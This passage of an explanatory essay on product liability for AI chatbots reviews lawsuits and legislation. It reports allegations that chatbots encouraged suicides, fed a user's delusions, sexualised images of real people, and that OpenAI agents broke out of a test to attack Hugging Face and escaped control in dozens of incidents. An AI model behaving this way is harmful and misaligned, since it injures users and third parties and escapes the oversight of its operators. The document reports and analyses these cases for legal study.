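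Some capabilities are easier to challenge as defects. If a developer could remove detailed knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily, and few honest users would miss it, leaving it in might be a defect. This depends on how much benefit users would lose with a safer version. They usually lose less when a developer changes a default than when it changes a general capability, so defaults are more exposed to this kind of claim.

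### Whether a chatbot is a product

Before a court can apply either test, it must decide whether a chatbot is a product. The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about harm to a user. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and she alleged that the app's design had contributed. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised features such as a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of a child.

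Character Technologies argued that its app was software, not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida rejected this argument on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She also declined to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025), but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

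The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and its order does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The distinction between an app and its ideas is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which does almost everything by writing. The suggestion to visit the manager at home is a message, but having the chatbot volunteer such suggestions is a design decision by the company. A claimant would do best to focus on that decision. A claimant who complained only that a chatbot gave accurate chemistry information might face the same difficulty as the mushroom pickers in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. An appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

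Several later complaints against OpenAI follow the same approach. Those in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* and *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) concern the death of a user, and allege a design defect under both strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and negligence, which does. In the Raine case, about a 16-year-old, OpenAI's defence cited misuse of ChatGPT and limits on its liability, according to Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In such a defence, "misuse" can include any use that the maker forbids, not only deliberate use of a model to cause harm.

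A California court is coordinating many of these suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more. One alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew a 15-year-old into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The claim is unproven, but it concerns what the product does by default. If courts accept that theory for harm to users, victims of other people's violence could adapt it.

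### Violence by ChatGPT users

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's lawsuit in state court alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). His own estate has filed a separate federal suit over his suicide. OpenAI tried to have the federal case dismissed or paused because of the state case. In April 2026 a judge refused, according to the Daily Journal (2026), but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The same conversations are therefore at issue in one case about harm to another person and one about harm to the user. The case over Adams's death does not clearly concern misuse, since the main allegation is that the chatbot fed a delusion, not that Soelberg used it as a tool for the killing.

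The suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are closer to misuse. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account, but the shooter opened another, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Survivors allege that OpenAI knew of the danger and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). One round of filings added 30 plaintiffs and brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

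The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting. Much of their case depends on whether the company had a duty to tell the police, a separate question from whether it designed ChatGPT badly. American law does not usually require people to warn others about a third person's plans. The best-known exception is for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, and OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has also argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases.

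The parties also disagree about the design. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures show that the safeguards often worked, but they don't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered or what the answers contained.

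OpenAI also says that, after a series of safer replies, the shooter complained about the new model and talked of switching to other AI tools. The shooter's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, OpenAI says, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If this is accurate, it helps OpenAI on causation, because ChatGPT may have contributed little in the last months before the attack. It would also be an example of a blocked user looking for a substitute, although it would not show whether the shooter found one as helpful. A judge has ordered the release of the conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), so more evidence may emerge.

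OpenAI makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replies that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges negligent entrustment as well as design defect. Negligent entrustment means giving something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The theory would fit a company that keeps serving a customer after its staff have discovered the customer's violent plans, and it does not require proof that the company wanted the violence.

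### Images made with Grok

The Grok episode led to legal claims about misuse in the strict sense, because users deliberately asked for sexualised pictures of other people. In January 2026 the author Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over such pictures of her, alleging that Grok's design made it unreasonably dangerous. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. California's attorney general has also been investigating the company, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

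This is perhaps the easiest of the cases here to fit into the risk-utility test, because an image editor that won't undress strangers is still useful for nearly everything else. xAI's restrictions in January also suggest that an alternative was feasible, although American courts often don't accept later repairs as proof that a product was defective. The type of injury may be a problem, because humiliation and distress are not physical injuries. A claimant might therefore also have to rely on privacy law or a statute about intimate images.

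### Actions by American states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and played a part in mass shootings and in suicides among its users. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other claimants to use the suit as a playbook, whether or not Florida wins.

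On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly claim that the company made unfounded promises of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most of the examples involve harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The states also allege that ChatGPT has helped people plan mass shootings (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has protections for younger users that many rivals lack, and that "no system can be perfect".

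A claim of deception differs from a claim of defective design. A company could lose because it exaggerated how safe its chatbot was, even if nobody could have built a safer one. It might avoid liability for deception by disclosing a danger it could easily have removed. But as well as penalties, the states want courts to order OpenAI to modify ChatGPT, and some also want limits on developing AI that improves itself, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

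California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI mainly concerns agents that acted without a malicious user. It centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. It also says that the company obstructed the state's investigation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI says that it is strengthening its safeguards and that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

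Four advocacy groups had made a wider claim a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and again concerns agents acting without human control. Such cases could lead to better monitoring, which might also catch criminals, but they will not settle what a company owes to people harmed by its customers.

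| Case | What it mainly concerns | Latest development |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Harm to the user | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine*, *Carrier* and similar suits | Harm to the user | No finding that ChatGPT was defective |
| Adams estate | A killing by a user | Continuing in April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge | Violence against others | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
| Florida State University | Violence against others | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
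| St. Clair | Misuse against others | xAI disputes where the case belongs |
| Florida | Violence against others and harm to users | Filed in June 2026 |
| Eight states | Mostly harm to users | Filed in October 2026 |
| California | Agents without a malicious user | Filed in November 2026 |

### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and can take into account the maker's continuing control after the sale. Chatbot makers keep such control because they can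 change the defaults at any time.

The directive also makes some of the evidence easier to get. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Crimes by third parties are a harder matter. A maker is liable only if its product is defective, though it cannot then reduce its liability just because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The directive's introductory text describes foreseeable use as including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. A planned attack is very different, so a European court might decide that people are not entitled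 to expect a general-purpose model to prevent one, though they could more easily expect it not to suggest one.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Someone whose photograph was sexualised could therefore claim if the images caused a diagnosable condition, but a scam victim who lost only money could not.

### Proposals in the US Senate

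In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. The Act would settle the argument in *Garcia* about whether software is a product, but courts would still have to decide when a criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation.

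Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. To qualify, developers would have to publish enough technical information. The reasoning is that a trained professional can check the output. This has little bearing on misuse, because a criminal would not check the output to prevent harm.

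Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in 2026 several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Prosecutors must normally prove a guilty state of mind for serious crimes, so criminal liability would bring back the difficulty of proving intent, which product liability avoids.

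None of these proposals has given the United States a general rule. In November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking Congress, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), for a duty of care that would require chatbot companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to children.

### Small developers, useful capabilities and speech

Howard's objection that only large companies could afford the lawyers applies to product liability too. A company with a few employees could go bankrupt defending a claim that it would eventually have won. The EU directive partly addresses this concern by exempting free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model is therefore safe from such claims. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away its model but earns money from related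 services.

A blanket exemption for open-weight models would be a mistake, because a free model can do as much harm as an expensive one. It is fairer to judge the developer by what it could have done before release. A court should not expect the developer to cut off users who run the model on their own computers, but might expect it to leave out dangerous specialised knowledge. If someone else later removes the safeguards, the developer can reasonably argue that the product has substantially changed, though this defence is weaker if it is well known in the field that removing them takes an hour.

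Liability could also lead companies to remove useful capabilities, for the same reason that strict copyright liability could make them block too much. Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that lawsuits could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The risk-utility test is supposed to prevent this by counting the benefits to everyone, not just the company's profits, and in theory it protects fluent writing quite well. In practice, jurors see one injured person but not the thousands of users a stricter model would have refused, and a company may settle or restrict its product to avoid the risk. Requiring claimants to name a specific alternative design, and to say what honest users would lose under it, would reduce this danger without protecting careless defaults.

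Liability also has little influence on a company that cannot pay damages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to remain in use under licence. The group therefore wants safety tests before release, with lawsuits as a fallback.

Free speech is the most difficult objection, because companies may respond to lawsuits by making their chatbots avoid whole subjects. Judge Conway's order did not settle whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. Stan notes that courts have so far rejected attempts to rely on Section 230, the law that protects American websites from liability for what their users post. But even if a company has no speech right in its chatbot's output, users have an interest in reading it. A rule that made companies liable for accurate information about weapons or politics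 would affect historians and journalists as well as criminals. A rule against volunteering the home address of someone the user is angry with would restrict much less, because users could still ask about the law, that person's conduct or how to complain.
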